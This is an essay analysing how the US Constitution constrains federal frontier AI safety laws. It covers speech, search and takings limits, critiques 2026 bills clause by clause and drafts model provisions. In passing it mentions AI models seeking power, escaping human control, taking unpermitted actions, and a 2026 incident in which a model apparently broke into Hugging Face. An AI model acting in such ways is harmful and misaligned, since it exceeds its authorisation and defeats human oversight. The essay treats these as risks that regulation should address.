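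Congress also has to allow for the chance that a violator never pays a fine. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $80 million by releasing a model before finishing its tests. If the maximum fine is $100 million and there is a 50 percent chance that the government will sue and win, the expected fine is only $50 million, so breaking the law would still be profitable. The maximum would have to exceed $160 million to make it unprofitable, or Congress could set the maximum at several times what the developer earned from the model.

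## Speech, searches and property as limits on a valid power

An AI safety statute can violate someone's rights even if it rests on a valid power, gives its regulator clear instructions and provides for juries. The most serious challenge would probably come under the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech." Developers could also invoke the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, to object to government evaluators in their offices, or demand payment under the Fifth, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

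### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

A developer's engineers write training code, which other programmers can read. Running that code on a huge amount of data produces the weights, which mean almost nothing to a human reader. The finished model uses the weights to produce text. A court could protect some of these and not others.

Training code has the clearest claim to protection as speech. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, that he needed an arms export license to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but other appeals courts have agreed that source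 code can be speech.

Congress may regulate what code does even if the code is speech. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the law targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets speech because of its subject or message. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that test.

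New Jersey makes it a crime to distribute some computer files for 3D-printing guns to people without a license. AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a unanimous Third Circuit panel dismissed a challenge by the company Defense Distributed. The panel said code can be protected speech but found that the company had not explained what made its files expressive. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling still improved technology companies' chances, because a company with better facts could win.

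Weights resemble the gun files more than Bernstein's program. Alan Rozenshtein argued in the legal publication Lawfare in 2024 that people use source code to communicate with each other, while weights only instruct a machine. Mark and Scher agree. A competing Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a good claim to count as "pure speech".

Model weights could be protected speech even though people cannot read them. The Second Circuit remarked in *Corley* that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But an author chooses a novel's words, whereas training sets billions of weights automatically. Rozenshtein probably has the better argument, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the question unclear but still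 recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights.

Model outputs have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than weights because people read them. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies partly on the public's right to receive information. The Supreme Court recognized that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a rule that the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. Barthold reasons that the right to read foreign propaganda extends to text written by a machine.

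Barthold also cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they use their own standards to choose which posts to show. He thinks AI developers make similar choices about training data and guardrails. But the majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses itself when an AI tool makes the choices. A developer decides what general values its model should have, but not what the model says in each conversation.

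Lower courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that it was. A chatbot can also give an opinion that its user and everyone at the company that made it would reject, as Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out, so it's hard to say whose speech that opinion is.

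The developer's choice of values has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, compares it to *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create websites for same-sex weddings. Anthropic writes a "constitution" for its Claude models and trains them to follow it, so an order to train them on different values might likewise force the company to speak. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees the same problem in regulating the content of these documents, though he thinks alignment work has the most leverage there.

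An AI statute should therefore regulate what a model can do, not the views it expresses. A rule against releasing a model that can break into a power company's network has little to do with speech, but requiring models to "promote American values" would almost certainly trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it.

### Testing the case for approval requirements

Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval requirement for releasing models but to be much more hostile to a law that makes AI research secret. They call the approval requirement an "administrative" prior restraint, a licensing system that courts allow if it has the right procedures. A secrecy law would produce "classic" prior restraints, orders that forbid publication outright.

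To defend approval requirements, they first argue that safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or helping to build weapons, and do not censor particular views. A court might therefore apply only intermediate scrutiny, as courts have usually done for software since *Bernstein*. If the court applied strict scrutiny, they think the government could still win by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful training for foreign terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent.

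The argument about conduct is convincing for some tests and doubtful for others. When a model breaks into a test network, the harm comes from what it does rather than what it says. But a biology test asks whether the model's answers would teach someone to make a pathogen, and those answers look like speech on a forbidden subject. Mark and Scher accept that a court might apply strict scrutiny here. The government's interest in preventing mass death is plainly compelling, so the dispute would be about whether the law covers too much. A test that counts only substantial help beyond what textbooks offer would be easier to defend than one that penalizes any discussion of dangerous germs.

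*Holder* offers limited support for restricting the publication of model weights. The Court emphasized that the law banned only support coordinated with foreign terrorist groups and left people free to say whatever they liked on their own. A developer that posts weights online is not coordinating with anyone. The case does show, however, that judges will defer to the government's predictions about security threats.

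The difference between administrative and classic restraints also matters less than Mark and Scher suggest. England's licensing of printers was the original prior restraint, and no procedures would make a law constitutional if it required newspapers to get their articles approved. An approval requirement for AI is defensible mainly because a frontier model is a tool that can act as well as produce text.

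*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) supports that view. Congress had banned American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok, an app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed the law burdened speech but unanimously upheld it. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data, a purpose unrelated to what anyone said on the app. It also gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about how China might use the data.

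The government had also worried that China would secretly change what Americans saw on TikTok, a concern much closer to speech than data collection is. The Court did not rely on that reason because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law to protect Americans' data alone. The drafters of an AI statute cannot count on a court to set aside a speech-related reason in the same way, and the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. Findings about cyberattacks and weapons would help defend an approval requirement, but a finding that models have a liberal or conservative bias would give a developer evidence that Congress wanted to control speech.

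### Safeguards for a license

The standard safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the board could delay a film for months while the theater sought a court hearing. Under the decision, a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. The censor may block the film only briefly in the meantime, and a judge must make the final decision quickly. Later cases add that the law must give officials clear standards.

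The Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a license does not need all of these safeguards if it has nothing to do with the content of speech. That case concerned permits for large events in parks. Congress should include them in an AI statute anyway, because it cannot be sure how a court will classify the tests. The approval requirement could contain this clause:

> (a) The Secretary may refuse to approve a model only if its test results show a danger named in section 5, and may not consider the opinions the model expresses.
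>
> (b) If the Secretary refuses, or does not decide within 30 days, the developer may object. Within 7 days of the objection, the Secretary shall ask a federal district court to uphold the block and shall bear the burden of proof.
>
> (c) The court shall rule within 45 days. The model remains blocked until the court rules.

A developer that objected at once would have a ruling within 82 days, which is slow for a film but reasonable for a technical dispute about a model. The clause does not approve a model automatically when the Secretary misses the deadline, because a developer could then release a dangerous model just by submitting it when the agency was busy. But if the court ruled late, the developer would have to keep waiting, and a judge who read *Freedman* strictly might want the block to end on a fixed date.

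The government gave Anthropic much less protection in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. EFF, the digital rights group that supported Bernstein, objected that code is still speech and that free expression depends on access to such tools.

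The letter is a poor model for a domestic license because Congress has exempted export decisions from most ordinary court review, so a developer has no guarantee of a quick ruling. The export rules do exempt software that is already widely available, an exception that an essay for the Harvard Law Review connects to First Amendment values. A domestic statute should have a similar exception, since blocking a copy of something anyone can download restricts speech without making people safer.

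### Keeping dangerous research secret

Some safety advocates also want to keep certain AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear weapons research. A new training method might let many groups build dangerous models, and nobody can take back a paper once it is online. But an order not to publish a paper directly restrains speech.

The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6 to 3. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat those words as the standard a secrecy order for AI research would have to meet.

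The government met a similar standard in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that a nuclear war would kill everyone and so end their right to speak. Unlike in the Pentagon Papers case, a statute expressly allowed the government to seek such an order. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much of the same information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

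Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 weakens that point, but it would not justify suppressing most research papers. Before a paper led to harm, someone would have to read it, obtain the computing power, train a model, and then misuse it or lose control of it. A judge would find it hard to call such harm immediate.

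Congress could reduce the risk by limiting secrecy to people who agree to it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication. An AI statute could use similar terms:

> A laboratory that accepts classified information or funding for classified research under this Act shall submit papers based on that information or research to the Secretary for review before publication. The Secretary shall respond within 30 days and may remove only classified information.

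This would not cover a private laboratory that works without the government's help. But such a laboratory may well keep its best methods secret for commercial reasons. Congress can also require it to protect its weights from thieves, because a security duty does not stop anyone who wants to speak.

### Reports to the agency and statements to the public

The First Amendment also limits laws that make people speak. Nearly every AI safety proposal requires developers to report something, so the outcome of current disclosure lawsuits matters a great deal. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court might apply.

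Courts by default apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. For commercial speech, such as advertising, they apply an intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), under which the law must directly serve a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The test that is easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under that test, the government may require a disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial," reasonably related to the government's interest and not too burdensome.

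Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. That changed after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a California law requiring anti-abortion pregnancy centers to post notices about state services, including abortion. The Court said that abortion was a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit has since rejected required cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer could make the same argument against a required warning that its model might escape human control.

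The Ninth Circuit is considering xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

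On November 18, the company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse his ruling, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California, told Transformer that the company would probably lose, but that the consequences would be serious if the state lost.

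A requirement to report to an agency is safer under the First Amendment than a requirement to make statements to the public. A company that sends test results to an official does not have to tell its customers anything, and businesses routinely file confidential reports with the government. Bernal made this distinction too. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he treated AB 2013 as requiring direct disclosure to the public, which under a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision generally gets strict scrutiny unless it is commercial speech.

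Even a law that keeps companies' disclosures confidential can face strict scrutiny. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess the risks their products posed to children. The businesses would have given these assessments only to the state's attorney general, on request. The court still applied strict scrutiny, because the law made companies give opinions about what content was harmful.

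| Hypothetical duty | Risk if the report goes to the agency | Risk if the developer must publish it |
|---|---|---|
| State how many operations the training took | Very low | Low |
| Give the model's score on each required test | Very low | Fairly low |
| List serious incidents from the past year | Low | Moderate, unless the statute defines "serious" |
| Estimate the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe | Moderate, because this is an opinion | High |
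| Warn users that AI could cause human extinction | Not applicable | Very high |

Congress could avoid most of the problem by letting the government do the publishing:

> (a) Within 15 days of a required test, the developer shall send the Secretary the method, the full results and a record of any action the model took that its instructions did not permit. (b) Within 15 days of receiving the report, the Secretary shall publish the name of the test and the model's score. The developer may publish a reply.

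When the Secretary publishes a score, the speech is the government's own, and nobody has forced the developer to say anything in public. But a Secretary who wanted to protect a company might publish late or not at all. Congress could add a separate duty for developers to publish their own scores, with a severability clause so that the duty to report to the Secretary would survive if a court struck down the duty to publish.

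A developer's safety framework is harder to classify. It is mostly factual if it lists tests, scores and responses, but it starts to resemble the assessments in the children's case if the statute makes the developer discuss whether AI threatens civilization. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, tie them to a product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

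### Evaluators inside companies

Testing a model before its release may require government evaluators to work inside the developer's offices, where they could see source code, internal messages and unreleased products. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, but its limits on searching a company's offices are very different from its limits on requesting a form.

The Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act under the commerce power and also rejected a Fourth Amendment challenge to its reporting duties. Hardy and colleagues explain that the court relied on *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let the government require banks to report large cash transactions. The Act required limited ownership reports with the same information from every covered company, gave officials no discretion over whom to ask, and restricted who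 could see the reports. A requirement to file a standard form about training runs would share all these features, but a rule letting an evaluator open any file would not.

The most important case on inspections is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the rule 5 to 4 because owners had no chance to get a neutral decision before they had to obey. The Court would have accepted a simple process in which an officer issued a written demand and could guard the records while a judge considered the owner's objection.

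An exception covers "closely regulated" industries, whose owners cannot expect much privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court let police inspect a junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest that requires surprise inspections, and the statute must limit the time, place and scope of those inspections. But the Court said in *Patel* that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

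Frontier AI might eventually become the fifth. The majority in *Patel* noted that hotels, unlike the other four, pose no clear and significant risk to the public, and a developer whose agents broke into another company could hardly say the same. But AI has no long history of close regulation, and a new statute cannot easily create one by declaring it. Congress should assume that the exception does not apply and provide for review by a judge:

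> (a) A developer with approval to train, use or release a covered model shall admit the Secretary's evaluators to the places and computer systems where it trains and tests the model.
>
> (b) Evaluators may observe and run the tests, and examine the records, that this Act requires. They may not search other records or personal devices without a warrant.
>
> (c) A developer may ask a federal magistrate judge to review any demand and need not comply until the judge rules. The judge shall rule within 48 hours. Until the ruling, the developer shall preserve the evidence, and the Secretary may order it to pause the model.

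Subsection (c) gives the developer the review that was missing in *Patel*, and the order to preserve evidence stops the developer from deleting it during the delay. The power to pause the model matters because a dangerous model could do great damage in 48 hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at power reactors, so a permanent government presence has precedent, although reactors have been under federal license from the start.

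### Physical access and trade secrets

Even a reasonable search might count as a taking of property. California once let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking because it gave outsiders a right to enter private land. The organizers were allowed at most 360 hours a year on a farm, while a full-time evaluator would spend about 2,000 hours a year at an AI company.

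The Court said, however, that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. The government may require access as a condition of a license or another benefit if the condition is closely related and proportionate to the risk. Subsection (a) of the evaluator clause therefore ties access to approval. A condition that lets three evaluators watch a frontier model's safety tests would probably be proportionate, but one that lets officials hold unrelated meetings in the building would not.

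A developer could reply that selling a product is an ordinary right, not a benefit from the government. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), holding that the government could not make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop in return for permission to sell the rest. But the Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, which the government may license on stricter terms. A covered model is surely closer to a pesticide than to a raisin, at least if the law covers only models that might cause serious harm.

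The main authority on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. Companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data about their pesticides, and Monsanto objected when the agency used its data to assess rivals' products and disclosed some of it. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the government had taken them depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted them. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so breaching that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the statute gave companies notice of how their data might be used, and a company that submitted data anyway had no such claim.

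Congress should therefore decide, before the first report arrives, what it will publish. The worst approach would be to make a vague promise of secrecy and later decide to release the data. But warning companies in advance does not always make disclosure lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, even though the companies knew about the law when they sold cigarettes there.

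The company xAI has raised the same objection to AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." Bernal accepted that training data might be a trade secret but found that the company had not shown that its data was especially sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. A safety statute can mostly avoid this dispute, because the public needs a model's test scores much more than it needs the recipe for training it. The clause could read:

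> (a) The Secretary may publish test names, scores and descriptions of serious incidents. All other information that a developer marks as a trade secret is confidential, and the Secretary may use it only to carry out this Act.
>
> (b) An evaluator who discloses confidential information commits a crime, and may not work for another AI developer for one year after leaving the Secretary's service.
>
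> (c) A developer may sue the United States for compensation if an action under this Act takes its property.

Subsection (c) matters because the usual remedy for a taking is money. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally have no reason to block a government action if the owner can get compensation afterward. The government would owe very little for the space an evaluator's desk takes up, but it could owe billions of dollars for a leaked training method.

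Congress should also say when a developer acquires a legal right to release its model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a revised version of Mark and Scher's paper, points out that the Due Process Clause protects such a right once it exists. The statute could provide that no right to release a covered model exists before approval. After approval, customers and investors will rely on the model, so the Secretary should give the developer notice and a hearing before permanently withdrawing permission. In an emergency, the Secretary could impose the 14-day halt first and hold the hearing before it ends.

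## Three 2026 proposals tested clause by clause

Three frontier AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, all worded specifically enough to test against these constitutional limits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties.

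| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, hire a verifier | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet government safety standards, admit evaluators, report incidents |
| Regulator | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department |
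| Who evaluates the developer? | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Power to block a model | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | The Secretary may block a release or order an emergency halt |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The treatment of state law has changed quickly. A co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Jacobs now describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep.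 Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Leaving stronger state laws in place removes the *Murphy* problem, including the risk that the safety duties would be struck down along with a preemption clause.

### The wording of the FRONTIER Act

The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), handles several constitutional problems well. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners. Because that duty depends on what the company does, not on what it possesses, the arguments against the Corporate Transparency Act would have little force here. The regulator must charge registration fees "sufficient to offset the expenses" of the registry, and the Supreme Court treated "sufficient" as a real limit in *Consumers'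 Research*. Fines can reach $1 million a day, but the Attorney General or a state attorney general has to sue for them, so the developer can have a jury.

The bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce," and that wording may leave a gap. After *Jones*, the arson case, a developer could argue that a model its own staff use in one building is not "used in" commerce. A judge would probably reject this, because another section expressly covers the risks of internal use. But nobody has used a model that is still in training, so the registry might not cover it yet. Adding "or affecting" before "interstate" would close most of the gap.

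The compute threshold is a more serious problem. The bill sets it at 10^26 operations and requires the regulator to choose the level that best captures the models posing catastrophic risk. But the regulator may only raise the threshold, so it could not cover a dangerous model built with 5 × 10^25 operations, whatever the evidence. Increases would also take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Congress should let the regulator raise or lower the threshold, up to a ceiling.

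Registration applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the registry as a way to learn who is operating at frontier scale, and mentions SSI, a secretive company worth $32 billion when its author last checked. A company like that could spend billions on AI without having to register, as long as its revenue didn't exceed $50 million.

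Under the bill's safety standard, a model passes if its anticipated benefits "outweigh" its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is probably enough guidance under the current nondelegation test, but it could permit a great deal of danger. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. Justice Gorsuch would also ask who decides what a life is worth in that calculation. Under the bill, private verifiers would make the first judgment.

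These verifiers have a right to "timely access upon request" to a developer's records, staff and systems. Because the developer chooses its own verifier, this is closer to financial auditing than to the horseracing law. The verifier recommends corrections and sends its report to the regulator. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that the June draft that preceded the bill let an attorney general go to court over a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release. In both cases, someone in government makes the final decision. The access right is still risky in the Fifth Circuit, but Congress could fix it by having the regulator issue any demand that the developer refuses.

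The official in charge would be an Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* calls this one of the most important positions in the world for frontier AI regulation. The bill gives the rulemaking and licensing powers directly to the Under Secretary, so a developer could cite *Arthrex* to argue that only a confirmed officer may hold them. Adding the phrase "subject to the Secretary's direction and review" to the bill would answer that objection.

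The bill also contains a smaller drafting mistake. The definitions section numbers its entries, but other parts of the bill cite them by letter, so the definition of a frontier developer depends on a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A court would almost certainly read this as the twelfth definition, since *l* is the twelfth letter, but developers would still raise the point.

### The riskiest clauses

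Most of the legal risk in the other two proposals comes from the provisions on approval before release, evaluators inside companies, liability, and limits on capability growth. All four would rest mainly on the commerce power, supported by the Necessary and Proper Clause.

| Clause | Power relied on | Likely objection | How strong is it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | Commerce | It is a prior restraint on speech. | Moderate, and strongest where the test concerns what a model tells people | List the dangers that justify refusal, and make the government defend each refusal in court quickly |
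| Evaluators in companies (SAFE) | Commerce, plus Necessary and Proper | It is an unreasonable search or a taking of property. | Strong if no judge can review a demand, and fairly weak otherwise | Limit access to test records, and let a magistrate judge hear objections |
| Limits on capability growth (SAFE) | Commerce | Congress left the main policy choice to an agency. | Moderate today, and strong under Gorsuch's test | Write a first limit into the statute, and have Congress vote on replacements |
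| Required human oversight (SAFE) | Commerce | The words do not clearly authorize a ban on automated research. | Strong if the agency uses them for a ban | State the ban, or the power to impose it, expressly |
| Liability for unintended model actions (SAFE) | Commerce | The rule is vague and may punish speech. | Weak for hacking, and strong for false statements | Define the actions that create liability |

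A developer is better off under an approval statute with published grounds and review by a judge than under the current practice, in which the government makes requests the developer cannot safely refuse. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light" (Center for American Progress describes both events). In August, five senators including Schiff asked the administration what legal authority it would invoke for such restrictions (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that informal pressure on booksellers could be an unlawful prior restraint.

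The MONITOR Act's use of private verifiers would be constitutionally safe if they only advised the regulator. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, considers letting either CAISI (the government's testing center) or licensed verifiers decide whether a model can be released. Letting a verifier's refusal alone block a release would face the objection from *Roberge*, the case about neighbors and a home for the elderly.

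The SAFE AI Act avoids the private-power objection by using government evaluators, who would test models before any internal or external use. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) describes replacing them with private monitors as a promising idea, but that change would not remove the Fourth Amendment problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads ran under federal regulations. A monitor that Congress requires would probably count as the government's agent too.

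The clause on capability growth doesn't make clear whether companies or CAISI would set the limit. As quoted by Hashim and colleagues, it lets CAISI require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" certain "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs." "Specify" could mean that each company picks its own limit and must then keep to it. That would raise few delegation problems, but a company could set its limit at hundredfold growth a year. The word could also mean that CAISI dictates the limit. That would be far more useful for safety but far easier to challenge, since the quoted words don't indicate how fast is too fast.

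Congress should choose between these readings. If it wants the stronger one, the word "inputs" already points to the fourfold limit on the computing power of each new training run. Congress could later vote to replace that limit.

The same draft would let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues think the two powers together would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. That reading is plausible, but a company would say it had oversight if a person reviewed its automated laboratory once a day. If CAISI then ordered the laboratory to close, a court would want clearer statutory language to support the order. The draft could provide it in one sentence: "CAISI may prohibit the use of a covered model to develop another model unless a person approves each training run."

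The liability clause is the easiest of these to defend because it compensates people after an injury, through an ordinary lawsuit, and doesn't require anyone to get permission before speaking. The Supreme Court allowed liability without fault when it upheld New York's workers' compensation law in *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917). In *Morrison*, the Court struck down a federal right to sue, but that right was against people accused of violence, whereas AI developers are companies running a commercial product.

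The difficulty is in the phrase "unintended actions." If a model posts a false story about a politician, that could count as an action, yet *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) forbids liability without fault for defamation. A developer could also escape by arguing that some user intended the harm. A narrower clause would avoid both disputes:

> A developer shall compensate any third party harmed when its covered model enters a computer system, transfers property or operates equipment without authorization, unless a user deliberately instructed the model to do so.

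Hugging Face could have sued under this clause after the July break-in. A person whom a chatbot insulted could not.

### If a court strikes down one part

When one provision of a statute is invalid, courts must decide whether the rest survives. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court asked whether the remaining provisions could work without the invalid one and whether Congress would still have wanted them. The Court presumes that they survive, and a severability clause strengthens that presumption.

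*Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) shows how much a severability clause can matter. Congress had banned most automated calls to cell phones, then exempted calls to collect government debts. Political groups argued that the exemption favored one kind of speech and asked the Court to strike down the entire ban. The Court agreed about the exemption but, citing a severability clause from 1934, struck down only that part, so the groups still could not make the calls.

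Courts are less willing to save part of a law when doing so would mean rewriting it. In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), the Court struck down all of Vermont's limits on campaign contributions because keeping some of them would have required adding words to the statute or leaving large loopholes. An AI statute should therefore put each ground for blocking a model in its own numbered paragraph. A judge who objected to the test for biology answers could then strike that paragraph and leave the one on hacking.

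A severability clause could read:

> If a court holds any provision of this Act invalid, or invalid as applied to some models or persons, every other provision and application remains in force. Congress would have enacted each duty in this Act without the others.

The second sentence addresses the question from *Alaska Airlines*, which is whether Congress would have enacted the rest of the statute without the invalid provision, but it has to be believable. It would be hard to believe if a court struck down the definition of "covered model," since no duty makes sense without that definition.

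Some provisions also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Making evaluators' access a condition of approval helps to defend that access against a claim that it takes property. But if a court struck down the approval requirement, the developer would receive nothing in return for admitting the evaluators. The statute should therefore give their access a second legal basis by describing their work as a safety inspection, subject to the same review by a magistrate judge. Congress should also make separate findings for each duty, so that evidence about hacking supports one and evidence about weapons supports another.

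### Fallback provisions

Congress can also write a weaker rule that takes effect only if a court strikes down the stronger one. It did so in a 1985 law on the federal deficit, which let the Comptroller General determine automatic spending cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give that power to an official it could remove. The law's fallback procedure then took effect, sending the cuts to Congress for a vote.

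A fallback for the approval requirement could work like this:

> While a court decision prevents the Secretary from enforcing section 10, a developer shall send the Secretary all required test results at least 30 days before releasing a covered model. The Secretary may ask a federal district court to block the release.

Under this fallback, the developer needs no permission, and a judge blocks a model only after the government shows it is dangerous. The drawback is that a release goes ahead if the Secretary does nothing. Other strong clauses can also have fallbacks.

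| If a court strikes down | This takes effect |
|---|---|
| Approval before release | 30 days' notice, and a right for the Secretary to seek a court order |
| Evaluators working in the company | Scheduled tests at a government facility |
| CAISI's power to limit capability growth | A fixed limit on computing power, written by Congress |
| Federal liability for model actions | State injury law, which the Act leaves in place |

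A fallback provision can change which bill has the larger expected reduction in risk. Suppose an approval requirement would cut risk by 10 units and has a 60 percent chance of surviving in court, for an expected reduction of 6 units. A narrower rule that would cut risk by 7 units and has a 90 percent chance of surviving has an expected reduction of 6.3. Now add to each bill a fallback that would cut risk by 5 units and has a 90 percent chance of surviving on its own. The fallback matters only if the main provision fails, so it adds 1.8 units to the approval requirement (0.4 × 0.9 × 5), for a total of 7.8, but only 0.45 to the narrower rule, for a total of 6.75.

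The fallback must be constitutional by itself, and it should not be harsher than the rule it replaces. A clause that banned all frontier training if a court rejected the approval requirement would look like a threat to the judges.

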